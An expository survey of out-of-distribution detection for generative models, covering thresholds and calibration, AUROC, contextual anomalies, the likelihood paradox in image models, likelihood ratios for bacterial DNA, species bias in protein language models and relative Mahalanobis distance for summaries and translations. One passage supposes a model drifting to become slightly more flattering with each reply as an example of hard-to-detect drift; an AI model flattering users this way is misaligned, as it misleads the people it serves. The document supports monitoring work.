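# Detecting out-of-distribution outputs of generative models across domains

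## How an output comes to be called unusual

Out-of-distribution detection is a branch of statistics and machine learning that tries to recognise data unlikely to have come from the same distribution as a given set of examples. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, date the term to 2017 and group the problem with four closely related ones that researchers had mostly studied separately: anomaly detection, novelty detection, outlier detection and open set recognition.

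A generative model is a program trained on many examples to produce new text, images, code or biological sequences. An out-of-distribution detector compares a model's outputs with a reference collection of normal outputs and flags those that are far from it. Operators want these flags because the model may have broken, its behaviour may have changed, or somebody may be using it to do harm.

Normal outputs vary a great deal. A general-purpose chatbot may write both contracts and limericks, and features that are ordinary in a limerick would be bizarre in a contract. A domain is a kind of output with its own normal range, such as news, code, poetry or clinical text. A detector with a global reference uses one reference distribution and one threshold for every domain, so it tends to flag ordinary fiction or code and miss abnormal outputs in plainer domains. The usual alternative is a conditional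 baseline, which is a reference or threshold that depends on the domain, prompt, language or other known context.

### The parts of a detector

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Formally, they treat the concept of normality as a probability distribution over everything that could be observed, with density p⁺. Anomalies are the observations whose density is no higher than some small cut-off τ, written {x : p⁺(x) ≤ τ}. Nobody knows p⁺ for office email or short stories, so the detector needs a stand-in, called the reference distribution, which is either a collection of normal examples or a model fitted to one.

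An anomaly score is a number that rises as an output departs from the reference. The most direct choice is s(x) = −log p(x), where p is the fitted model's estimate, so improbable outputs score high. This can fail badly, especially for images. Other detectors convert each output into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure its distance to the embeddings of the nearest reference examples.

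A score only ranks outputs, so the operator picks a threshold and flags every output that scores above it. The threshold is usually set using a calibration set, which consists of normal examples that were not used to fit the model. If the operator can tolerate flagging 1% of normal outputs and has 10,000 calibration examples, the threshold is the score that 100 of them exceed. A threshold set on the training examples would be too low and cause more false alarms than planned, because a fitted model tends to score its own training examples too low.

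The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on the application. Ruff and colleagues point out that a high rate may be worth accepting in medical diagnosis, where missing an anomaly is harmful, but is a nuisance in monitoring tasks that generate a lot of data. *Anomaly Detection*, a widely used survey by Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2007), makes the same point about network security, where a false-alarm rate of a few percent across millions of items can overwhelm an analyst.

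A threshold also depends on the data used to calibrate it, and its false-positive rate may not hold on other data. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) demonstrates this with eight detectors of machine-written text, for which human writing is the normal class. The experimenters set each detector's threshold on the same 2,000 human texts so that it flagged at most 5% of them, then applied those thresholds unchanged to other benchmarks. On one of these, DetectRL-X, the share of human texts flagged ranged from 3.87% to 30.20% depending on the detector.

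### Measuring the errors

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal outputs that the detector flags. If it flags 10 of 1,000 ordinary emails, the FPR is 1%. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of anomalous outputs that it flags. If it flags 30 of 40 garbled emails, recall is 75%. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never lowers either, so one rate means little without the other.

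The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against FPR at each threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a random anomaly scores above a random normal item, with ties counting half. Suppose two anomalies score 3 and 5 and two normal items score 1 and 4. The anomaly scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0.

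Some papers reverse the positive and negative labels. *In or Out?* (2023), on evaluating image detectors, treats normal inputs as the positive class, so its "false positive rate" is the share of anomalous inputs that the detector wrongly accepts, or one minus recall as defined above. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) treats anomalies as positive. AUROC is the same under either convention.

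Perplexity is the commonest measure of surprise for text. A language model reads a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a probability in light of the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

PP = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

If every token in a ten-token sentence has probability 1/10, the perplexity is 10, as though the model were choosing among ten equally likely continuations at each step. If one of those tokens is instead an invented name with probability 1/1,000, and the other nine still have probability 1/10, the perplexity rises to about 16, even though the sentence may be a perfectly good one from a fantasy novel.

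### Odd anywhere, or odd here

Chandola and colleagues distinguish point anomalies, which stand out against all the data, from contextual anomalies, which stand out only in their setting. A card payment far above anything its owner normally spends is a point anomaly. They also imagine someone who spends $100 a week on shopping except at Christmas, when the bill reaches $1,000. Spending $1,000 in a week in July would be a contextual anomaly, even though the same sum is routine in December. They divide each item's attributes into contextual attributes, which fix the setting (the date), and behavioural attributes, which the detector judges (the amount).

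Ruff and colleagues account for context t by replacing the density p⁺(x) with the conditional density p⁺(x | t). One of their examples is a price of $1 for an Apple share, which might have been normal before 1997 but would have been an anomaly in 2021.

Both kinds of anomaly occur in text. A page of random characters is wrong in nearly any document, while a talking dragon is a problem in a quarterly report but not in a bedtime story. A detector that scores the report against all the text a model has ever produced may not flag it, because that text includes many dragons. This is the basic weakness of a global reference. When a contextual anomaly falls well within the overall range of normal values, no threshold on the unconditional score will catch it without also flagging many normal items.

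Conditioning on context requires someone to specify what the context is. Chandola and colleagues treat this as part of how the analyst poses the problem, and warn that in some applications a sensible context is hard to define. For a card payment, the context may be the date, which is on the receipt. For a chatbot's output, the operator may have a system prompt, a user's request, or only the text itself. With only the text, the operator would have to guess the domain from the text being checked.

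### Three reasons for a high score

Even a well-conditioned score is only a measurement of distance, and outputs can be distant for quite different reasons.

An output can be unusual for three reasons. The first is legitimate novelty, where the output is unusual for the reference but right for what the user asked, such as a story with an invented name. The second is drift or malfunction. Drift is a change in the model's behaviour, over time or within a conversation, that the context does not call for. An example of malfunction is a summariser that keeps repeating one sentence. The third is misuse, where a person uses the model to do harm.

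Novel patterns, malfunctions and misuse call for different responses. Chandola and colleagues note that after detecting a novel pattern, analysts typically add it to the model of normal behaviour. Adding a malfunction to that model would train the detector to ignore the fault. Misuse depends on a person's purpose, so investigating it means examining the request and the user, perhaps more than the output.

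The score alone cannot distinguish between different kinds of unusual output. Ruff and colleagues illustrate a similar distinction with cats. If the normal distribution consists of cats, a dog is an anomaly because it comes from another distribution, a LaPerm is an outlier because it is a rare breed of cat, and a newly bred variety is a novelty. They still use a single word for all three, because the methods for finding low-probability points are essentially the same in each case.

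Misuse need not score high at all. Chandola and colleagues list malicious people adapting their behaviour to look normal as one of the field's standing difficulties. A fraudulent invoice reminder in clean business English, for example, may be about as typical as any office text a model writes. Misuse is also rare, so even a detector with a low FPR may raise most of its alarms on something else. Drift can also be hard to detect. Chandola and colleagues describe collective anomalies, in which each item is unremarkable but the sequence is not, such as a heart trace that stays at an ordinary low value for abnormally long. A detector that scores replies one at a time could similarly miss a model becoming slightly more flattering with each reply.

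### One threshold over office text and fiction

Invented numbers can illustrate the arithmetic of a global threshold. Suppose 95% of a model's normal outputs are office text, with anomaly scores that follow N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 5% are fiction, with scores that follow N(2,1), which has the same spread but a mean two points higher. Fiction scores higher because the reference consists mostly of office text, so fiction looks unusual by comparison.

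The operator wants a 1% FPR and calibrates on the pooled outputs. The threshold t must therefore satisfy

0.95 · P(N(0,1) > t) + 0.05 · P(N(2,1) > t) = 0.01,

which puts t near 2.95. At that point the detector flags 0.16% of normal office text and 17% of normal fiction. In 100,000 normal outputs there are 95,000 office texts, which yield about 150 false alarms, and 5,000 pieces of fiction, which yield about 850. One domain with a twentieth of the traffic supplies 85% of the false alarms, and the headline figure of 1% is still correct.

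Suppose anomalous office texts score N(2.5,1), well above normal office text but only slightly above normal fiction. The global threshold of 2.95 catches about 33% of them. A threshold set for office text alone at a 1% FPR would be 2.33 and would catch 57%. The global reference therefore flags too much fiction and also misses office anomalies that a simpler, office-only detector would have caught.

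Fiction's own threshold has the opposite effect, because it reduces both false alarms and recall. Suppose the scores of anomalous fiction follow N(4.5,1), which is again 2.5 points above what is normal for the domain. The global threshold catches 94% of this anomalous fiction. Fiction's own threshold at a 1% FPR is 4.33, which catches 57%.

| Rule | Normal office text flagged | Normal fiction flagged | Recall, office anomalies | Recall, fiction anomalies | False alarms per 100,000 normal outputs |
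|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled threshold (2.95) | 0.16% | 17% | 33% | 94% | 1,000 |
| A threshold per domain (2.33 and 4.33) | 1% | 1% | 57% | 57% | 1,000 |
| The office threshold for everything (2.33) | 1% | 37% | 57% | 99% | about 2,800 |

The total number of false alarms is the same in the first two rows. Separate thresholds move 800 of them from fiction to office text, where they raise the false-alarm rate less because there is far more text. Whether overall recall improves depends on where the anomalies are. If they split between the domains as normal traffic does, separate thresholds raise overall recall from about 36% to 57%. But if more than about 40% of all anomalies occur in fiction, the pooled threshold catches more in total. An operator with reason to expect that might rationally keep the pooled threshold, but should then be open about the extra false alarms it causes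 in fiction.

The last row of the table shows the case where the operator wants good recall on office text but cannot tell the domains apart. Better tuning would not help much. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) derives a general limit for detectors of machine-written essays. For any group of writers, the FPR is at least the detector's recall minus the total variation distance between that group's writing and the machine's. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes, so 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The distance between normal fiction, N(2,1), and anomalous office text, N(2.5,1), is about 0.20, so any rule that uses only this score and catches 57% of office anomalies must flag at least 37% of normal fiction. Doing better requires more information, either about the context or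 in the score itself.

Pooling the domains reduces recall at the operator's 1% FPR by more than a third, but AUROC falls only from 0.96 within each domain to 0.95 when the anomalies are split across domains in the same proportions as the traffic. AUROC changes so little because most of the pairs it compares lie far from the threshold.

The example assumes the two-point gap between domains, but a difference in group size alone can produce such a gap. In *FairOD*, Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020) study detectors that single out people for audits. They simulated two groups and varied only their relative size. As one group shrank, its outlier scores rose and the detector flagged its members comparatively more often. They add that when auditors have limited capacity, too much attention to the minority implies too little to the majority, which is the social equivalent of the first row of the table.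 *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024), a study of face images, conjectures that a neural network with limited room to encode its data uses that room for common features and represents rare groups poorly.

Recall is equal in the second row only because the example places anomalies 2.5 points above normal in both domains. Shekhar and colleagues point out that equal flag rates across groups are generally incompatible with equal recall across groups, so a designer has to choose between them.

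### The price of separate baselines

Real detectors show the same pattern, though less clearly. *READER* (2026) compares detectors of machine-written text using one threshold for all domains and using a separate threshold for each, with thresholds chosen to give the best results on the test data. Most of the existing detectors are less accurate with the single threshold. King, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data*, tested the idea on eight datasets of records such as bank customers, network logins and census returns. They trained one neural network to reconstruct whole records, and a second of the same design to reconstruct the rest of a record given one contextual feature, such as occupation. The worse the reconstruction, the higher the record's anomaly score. For the contextual version, they divided each score by the largest training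 score in the same context, which has the effect of setting a threshold for each context.

Their theoretical case rests on the law of total variance, by which the overall variance of the data equals the average variance within contexts plus the variance between the contexts' averages. A conditional detector is affected only by the variance within one context at a time. In the office-and-fiction example, the variance within each domain is 1 and the variance between them adds only 0.19. But the difference between domains has a larger effect in the upper tail, where thresholds sit and most of the data is fiction, so the variance argument probably understates the benefit of conditioning when the unusual domain is small.

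Average AUROC rose moderately, from 0.760 to 0.797. It improved on four datasets, stayed level on two and fell on two. Nearly three quarters of the net gain came from a single dataset on solar flares, the smallest of the eight, with 1,066 records and 43 anomalies. The average gain is therefore an unreliable guide to results on other datasets.

The main drawback is the amount of data required. King and colleagues condition on a single feature partly because combinations of features split the records into groups too small to estimate anything from. If a domain has only ten normal examples, a new normal output has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring above all of them, since each of the eleven is equally likely to be the highest. Even a threshold set at the highest calibration score therefore gives an expected false positive rate of 9%. Reaching 1% this way takes 99 examples.

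Having only ten references is realistic. *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization* (Wilkinghoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) deals with recognising faulty machines by their sound, and one of its benchmarks supplies 990 normal recordings of each machine from one acoustic setting and 10 from another. With so few references, everything in the second setting looks distant, and the best threshold for one setting can be very poor for the other. The method keeps a single threshold and rescales the score. It divides the distance from a new recording to each reference by the summed distances from that reference to its own nearest neighbours, then takes the smallest result. An isolated reference has distant neighbours, so recordings near it get lower anomaly scores than before. The method needs no domain labels, and it improved detection consistently across several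 datasets and types of embedding. It presumably has a drawback like the one for fiction in the table, since a faulty recording near an isolated reference has its score lowered too.

Rescaling helps little when the reference contains nothing from a domain. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series across Heterogeneous Domains* (2025) describes normal data as a mixture of all possible domains, only a few of which appear in any training set. Normal and anomalous items from any other domain both look improbable, and nobody can predict in advance how improbable.

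Separate baselines also make the detector depend on the domain label, and a wrong label leads it to apply the wrong threshold. In the worked example, it applies the office threshold of 2.33 to normal fiction mislabeled as office text and flags 37% of it. It applies the fiction threshold of 4.33 to anomalous office text mislabeled as fiction and catches about 3% of it.

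## Images, genomes and proteins: why raw likelihood misleads

By 2018 deep generative models modelled images well enough that many researchers expected −log p(x) to work as an anomaly score. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) and found that out-of-distribution images often got lower anomaly scores than in-distribution ones.

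A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN, than to CIFAR-10 test images. Glow turns an image into random noise through reversible steps, so it can compute an exact density. Likelihood is reported here in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a more probable image. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the house numbers, which are unlike anything in the training set.

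After training on pictures of clothes (FashionMNIST), Glow also gave handwritten digits (MNIST) a higher likelihood than clothes, at 1.833 bits against 2.958. After training on celebrity faces, it gave house numbers a higher likelihood than faces. After training on the large ImageNet collection, it gave higher likelihoods to house numbers and, by a modest margin, to CIFAR images. Two other kinds of model failed the same way on the clothes and CIFAR-10 tests: PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and the variational autoencoder, which compresses images and reconstructs them. Averaging five Glow models did not help. The effect runs in only one direction, since a Glow trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood.

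Researchers now call this the likelihood paradox. A detector that flags improbable images would pass nearly all the house numbers and flag animals and vehicles instead.

### Plain images and typical sets

Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the result to differences in variance. They approximated the model's log density by a quadratic curve around the average image. If two datasets have the same average image, the difference in their mean log-likelihood depends only on the density's curvature and each dataset's variance. The density falls away from its peak, so the dataset with less variance gets the higher likelihood. House numbers and CIFAR-10 have roughly the same average, and the house numbers vary less in all three colour channels. The calculation is crude and applies most cleanly to a simplified Glow, but it implies that moving every pixel towards mid-grey should raise an image's likelihood,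 and this happened for both datasets. Images of a single flat colour were the most probable of all, at 0.589 bits.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the problem to complexity rather than variance. The two often go together, but a chessboard pattern has high variance and is still very easy to predict. Their correction compares the model's likelihood with an estimate of the image's complexity, which can be its compressed file size. If an image compresses to a small file, it is simple, and a high likelihood is weaker evidence that it is in-distribution. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that complexity also dramatically affects the likelihoods of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages.

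A third explanation is that samples from a high-dimensional distribution can fall far from where its density is highest. In a Gaussian distribution with 100 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest at the origin. But the squared distance of a random draw from the origin is a sum of 100 squares that each average 1, so the distance is about 10. Roughly 95% of draws lie between 8.6 and 11.4 from the origin. The density at the origin is e⁵⁰ times the density at distance 10, or about 5 × 10²¹ times, but the region near the origin has so little volume that fewer than one draw in ten trillion falls within 5 of it.

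The shell that holds nearly all the draws is the distribution's typical set. Formally, it is the set of points whose −log p(x) is close to its average, the entropy H. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggested in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that house numbers lie outside a CIFAR-10 model's typical set, nearer the peak of its density. This would explain why the model never generates anything like a house number despite assigning them such high likelihood.

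They turned the idea into a test for a batch of M images:

score = | (1/M) · Σ −log p(xₘ) − H |

They estimated H from the training images and set the threshold by repeatedly drawing batches from held-out normal images. Because of the absolute value, the test flags batches that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable. It detected the anomalies in several of the difficult dataset pairs, though results for the same pair varied drastically between kinds of model. It also misses anomalies whose likelihood is about average.

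### Subtracting a background

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a similar failure when trying to recognise DNA fragments from bacteria that were missing from the training data. The likelihoods depended heavily on GC-content, the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. A fragment from an unknown bacterium could get a high likelihood just because its mix of letters suited the model. Like the domain in the office-and-fiction example, GC-content shifts the score for reasons unrelated to the anomaly. In the clothes images, the equivalent was the proportion of black background pixels, which had a correlation of 0.85 with the likelihood.

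Their remedy starts by supposing that an item x has a background part x_B, described by such general statistics, and a semantic part x_S, containing the patterns specific to the normal data. If the two parts are independent, then

log p(x) = log p(x_B) + log p(x_S).

The background term can swamp the other one, and there is usually no easy way to separate the parts of a real image or genome. Ren and colleagues therefore trained a second model, p₀, on corrupted copies of the training data. They picked positions at random, usually 10% to 20% of them, and replaced the letter or pixel value at each with a different one. This destroys many of the specific patterns and leaves the general statistics roughly intact. The likelihood ratio is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

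LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)
= [log p(x_B) − log p₀(x_B)] + [log p(x_S) − log p₀(x_S)]
≈ log p(x_S) − log p₀(x_S).

The first bracket vanishes if both models fit the background equally well. The remainder measures how much better the full model predicts the item than a model that has learned only the general statistics. A low ratio suggests an anomaly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fragment from a known bacterium has a log-likelihood of −330 under the full model and −342 under the background model. A fragment from a new bacterium has −325 and −327. The new fragment looks more normal on raw likelihood, but its log-likelihood ratio is only 2, compared with 12 for the known one.

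Ren and colleagues compared the two scores on three tests, for which these are the AUROCs:

| Normal data | Anomalies | Raw likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes (FashionMNIST) | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| Bacterial classes discovered before 2011 | Bacterial classes discovered after 2016 | 0.626 | 0.755 |

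The image results are very strong, but digits and clothes are very different. The genome test is closer to a real application, because the new bacteria are scattered among the known ones on the same family tree and each fragment has only 250 letters. When set to catch 80% of the new fragments, the detector still wrongly flagged 47% of the known ones, down from 66% with raw likelihood. It did better on bacteria genetically further from the training set.

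Ren and colleagues tuned the corruption rate on a separate set of anomalies, such as greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 images or bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016. They report that simulated anomalies can work for this tuning when real ones are unavailable, but an operator who guesses badly about future anomalies should expect worse results than theirs.

The ratio doesn't remove the problem of legitimate novelty either. The clothing images with the lowest ratios showed items with rare patterns, such as striped dresses and sandals with high ropes, so these would be the first false alarms.

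Later methods for text also correct for a background. Examples are the relative Mahalanobis distance, used for summaries and translations, and the Binoculars ratio, used to detect machine-written prose.

### Whether any density score can work

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that better models would not solve the problem. Even if a model matched the true density exactly, that density would depend on how the data are represented, and the choice of representation should not affect whether an item is abnormal.

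A workshop makes cubes with sides equally likely to be any length from 1 to 2 cm. If we describe the cubes by side length, they all have the same probability density. If we describe them by volume, they run from 1 to 8 cm³, and the density falls from 1/3 for the smallest cubes to 1/12 for the largest, because the same difference in side length covers a wider range of volumes when the cubes are large. A density threshold would now flag the largest cubes, although the cubes themselves haven't changed.

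Le Lan and Dinh prove a much stronger version of this. For continuous data, a reversible re-encoding can give the points almost any densities, including ones that reverse the original ranking. Typicality tests also fail, because another re-encoding makes the whole distribution uniform, and then every point passes. The ratio of two densities stays the same, because re-encoding multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels.

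But a ratio needs a background distribution, and Le Lan and Dinh describe choosing one as an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. On this view, using raw likelihood also involves a guess, since it is equivalent to using a ratio with a uniform background. That background treats every arrangement of pixels as an equally likely anomaly, an assumption that doesn't fit anomalies such as images of house numbers.

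The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a density score may still work well on a particular representation. The proof uses deliberately contrived re-encodings, and Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely alter their data this way. Researchers also disagree about what caused the original failures. Le Lan and Dinh discuss concurrent work by researchers who agree that no test can beat chance against a completely unspecified kind of anomaly, but who attribute the paradox to badly estimated densities. Those researchers assume that the distributions of normal and anomalous images never overlap. Le Lan and Dinh doubt this, since adding even the slightest random noise to the images makes the two distributions overlap.

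In the most direct recent reply, *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) maintain that "likelihood is not inherently flawed" and attribute its failures to properties of raw image data. When they estimated likelihood with a diffusion model on the embeddings from a pre-trained image encoder, it performed on par with the best existing methods. This result supports using likelihood in practice, but it doesn't refute the theoretical argument, because the encoder has built-in assumptions about which differences between images matter. Le Lan and Dinh say a detector needs this kind of prior knowledge.

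Other work suggests that a better density model isn't necessarily a better detector. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) found that partly trained flow models (the family that includes Glow) did at least as well at detection as fully trained ones, and usually better. Stopping training early doesn't always solve the problem, though, because in the 2018 experiments the house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout training.

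Researchers were still working on the paradox in 2026. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) approaches it through entropy. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes likelihood ratios, complexity corrections and typicality tests for reducing a model's response to one number or a few. It instead compares batches of data using the likelihoods at every node of a probabilistic circuit, a model that builds a complicated distribution out of many simple ones.

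### Given inputs and generated outputs

The image and genome tests all scored inputs that people had collected, such as photographs and sequenced bacteria, not outputs of a generative model. A detector can apply the same formulas to outputs, and can compute a likelihood ratio for a generated image as easily as for a photograph. But the AUROCs from these tests can't be assumed to hold for outputs, because a model's mistakes may look nothing like house numbers or newly discovered bacteria.

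Nearly all of a model's random samples fall in its own typical set by construction, however bad they are, which is not true of collected inputs. To evaluate outputs, the operator therefore needs a reference fitted to something other than the model's own output.

Many systems also favour high-probability outputs instead of sampling at random. This moves outputs towards the peak of the density, where −log p(x) is low and an ordinary one-sided threshold flags nothing. A summariser that keeps repeating one sentence could go undetected for this reason, since each repetition tends to make the next one easier to predict. The two-sided typicality score looks more useful here than it did for photographs, although the 2019 experiments did not test it on generated text.

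### Proteins from thinly sampled species

Protein language models learn to predict the amino acids in a protein roughly as text models predict words. Biologists use the likelihoods these models assign as a proxy for fitness, meaning how well a protein functions, to judge existing proteins and choose new designs.

*Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling across the tree of life* (Ding and Steinhardt, 2024) found that protein language models assign systematically higher likelihoods to sequences from some species than from others, whatever the protein. Ding and Steinhardt traced much of the difference to the databases, which contain far more sequences from some species than from others. They estimated an effective count for each species by adding in sequences from other species, with more weight for those that share a recent common ancestor. A rarely sequenced species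 can therefore still get high likelihoods if its close relatives have been sequenced heavily. According to Valence Labs' summary of the paper, species identity explains between 26% and 69% of the variance in likelihood, depending on the model, after controlling for the type of protein.

This strongly affects a detector with a global reference. Suppose two species supply equal numbers of proteins, and normal proteins have anomaly scores distributed as N(−1,1) for the heavily sampled species and N(1,1) for the other. Species then explains half the variance in scores, well within the reported range. A pooled threshold with a 1% false positive rate is about 3.05. It flags 2% of normal proteins from the thinly sampled species and about 0.003% from the other, so nearly all false alarms are proteins from the thinly sampled species. If defective proteins score 2.5 points above normal for their species,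 the pooled threshold catches 67% of them in the thinly sampled species but only 6% in the heavily sampled one. A separate threshold for each species, also set at a 1% false positive rate, would catch 57% in both.

Viral proteins are a real example. In *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) found that a main direction in the embeddings of ESM, a family of protein models, follows perplexity. Well-modelled proteins from cells sit at one end, shuffled or random sequences at the other, and viral proteins in between. A detector based on perplexity would therefore score a working viral protein as closer to random than a well-modelled cellular protein. But the embeddings also contain information beyond perplexity that separates viral proteins from others. This suggests that a detector could recognise a protein as viral and judge its perplexity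 against that of other viral proteins, though Bigot and colleagues did not build such a detector.

Biologists have long known about uneven sampling. *Fast and accurate multivariate Gaussian modeling of protein families* (2014) gave less weight to clusters of similar sequences when fitting its model, so that heavily sequenced groups would not dominate. *From Likelihood to Fitness* (2025) instead corrects the scores without changing the model. It averages them over related sequences under similar evolutionary pressures, which improves predictions of how mutations affect a protein.

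Correcting by species is harder for generated proteins because a newly designed protein doesn't belong to any species. The operator could use the baseline for the natural protein the designer started from, or for the organism that will produce the new one, but these might give different answers.

The bias also affects protein design, because searching for sequences with high likelihood tends to move designs towards the proteins of heavily sampled species, whether or not those suit the purpose. Ding and Steinhardt show that this can be harmful when the aim is to make a protein more stable at high temperatures. A plausible reason is that the useful adaptations occur in heat-loving microbes that the databases cover thinly. A detector with the same bias would make the problem worse by flagging the heat-stable designs and passing the conventional ones.

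Very high likelihood is not a reliable sign of quality. *Protein Language Model Fitness Is a Matter of Preference* (2024) compared model predictions with hundreds of experiments measuring the effects of mutations. The predictions were worse when the starting protein's likelihood was unusually low or unusually high. Further training without fitness labels improved predictions for low-likelihood proteins.

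Further training can also change which sequences a design model tends to generate. *Decoding the physicochemical basis of taxonomy preferences in protein design models* (2025) reports that each model's generated sequences converge on a characteristic profile of physical properties. Training the ProteinMPNN model on proteins adapted to alkaline conditions shifted its preferences towards the features of those proteins, while its designs remained compatible with the intended structures. A model adapted this way would probably be a better reference for designing an alkaline-tolerant enzyme than one trained on every protein in the database.

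## Summaries and translations: measuring distance against a background

Summarisers and translators learn from pairs of texts, such as a news article and a human-written summary. The human-written half of each pair can serve as a reference that doesn't come from the model's own output. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) uses these references in a detector for models that turn one text into another. The detector's score applies the same kind of subtraction to embeddings as the 2019 work on likelihood ratios, which Jie Ren also led, applied to likelihoods.

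### From a summary to a score

Both of their models have an encoder, which converts the input text into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which writes the output one token at a time while drawing on those lists. For each output token i, the decoder's final layer produces a list of numbers gᵢ, known as a hidden state. The average over all T tokens is the output embedding:

w = (1/T) · Σ gᵢ

The next step is to fit a Gaussian to the embeddings of the human-written outputs in the training data. This Gaussian has a mean μ and a covariance matrix V, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new embedding is from the mean, scaled by how much the reference varies in that direction:

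MD(w) = (w − μ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (w − μ)

Strictly, this is the square of the distance, but the detector uses it without taking the square root. If the coordinates vary independently, the score is the sum of the squared deviations, each divided by that coordinate's variance. A deviation of 3 adds 9 to the score if the variance is 1, but only 1 if the variance is 9.

Ren and colleagues then ran the model on a broad sample of web text and fitted a second Gaussian, with mean μ₀ and covariance V₀, to the embeddings of what it produced. The relative Mahalanobis distance is the difference between the two:

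RMD(w) = MD(w; μ, V) − MD(w; μ₀, V₀)

A negative score suggests that the output belongs to the training domain, and a positive score suggests that it belongs to the web at large. Because the background uses the model's own outputs, nobody has to write summaries of web pages. These outputs may also make the two domains easier to tell apart, because the model makes more mistakes on unfamiliar pages.

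A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows what the subtraction does. The first coordinate represents length, and the second represents how conversational the text is. The training summaries have mean (0, 0) and a variance of 1 in each coordinate. The background has mean (0, 4), with a variance of 1 for length and 4 for conversational tone.

Summary A is formal but unusually long, at (3, 0). Its distance is 3² = 9 from the training summaries and 3² + 4²/4 = 13 from the background, so its relative distance is 9 − 13 = −4. Summary B is of average length but rather chatty, at (0, 2). Its distances are 2² = 4 and 2²/4 = 1, so its relative distance is 4 − 1 = 3.

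The threshold that flags 5% of normal training-domain summaries is about 6.0 for the plain distance and 1.3 for the relative distance. With these thresholds, the plain distance flags A but not B. The relative distance does the opposite, because length varies equally in both Gaussians and cancels out.

### Testing on other sources

Ren and colleagues further trained PEGASUS, a summarisation model, on BBC articles with short summaries. They tested it on news from CNN and the Daily Mail, on articles from 38 other news publications (Newsroom), and on informal stories and conversations. They call the news sources near OOD, because they resemble the training data without matching it, and the rest far OOD. Vocabulary overlap supports this division, since the BBC training data and the CNN/Daily Mail articles share 31% of their combined vocabulary, compared with 10% for the BBC data and SAMSum, a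 collection of casual dialogues.

The translator worked from English to French and had learned from a standard collection, WMT15. Its tests included legal and medical texts, the Koran, software documents, film subtitles and Reddit comments. These are some of the AUROCs, with the model's outputs on held-out training-domain texts as the normal class:

| Source of the input | Perplexity | Plain output distance | Relative output distance |
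|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail (summaries) | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Newsroom (summaries) | 0.665 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| SAMSum dialogues (summaries) | 0.851 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Medical texts (translations) | 0.363 | 0.784 | 0.845 |
| Koran (translations) | 0.657 | 0.838 | 0.939 |
| Legal texts (translations) | 0.392 | 0.482 | 0.355 |

On CNN/Daily Mail, perplexity did worse than guessing. The model's summaries of these articles tended to have lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles, much as the image models assigned higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs they had trained on. Averaging perplexity over ten randomised runs of the model raised the AUROC only to 0.497.

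Most of the improvement for summaries came from measuring distance between embeddings, since the plain distance already reached 0.944. Subtracting the background made more difference when Ren and colleagues used the encoder's states to score the articles instead of the summaries, raising the AUROC for CNN/Daily Mail from 0.651 to 0.828. This fits a pattern described in *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which the plain distance works on far OOD data but often fails on near OOD data. According to the same paper, the relative version relies on statistical assumptions that often don't generalise across datasets.

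Ren and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to separate training-domain embeddings from background ones. It did even better on CNN/Daily Mail, at 0.989, but its scores for near and far sources largely overlapped. With the relative distance, scores for the other news sources fell between those for the BBC and the conversations. This separation is more useful to an operator who wants to accept slightly unfamiliar articles and reject very unfamiliar ones.

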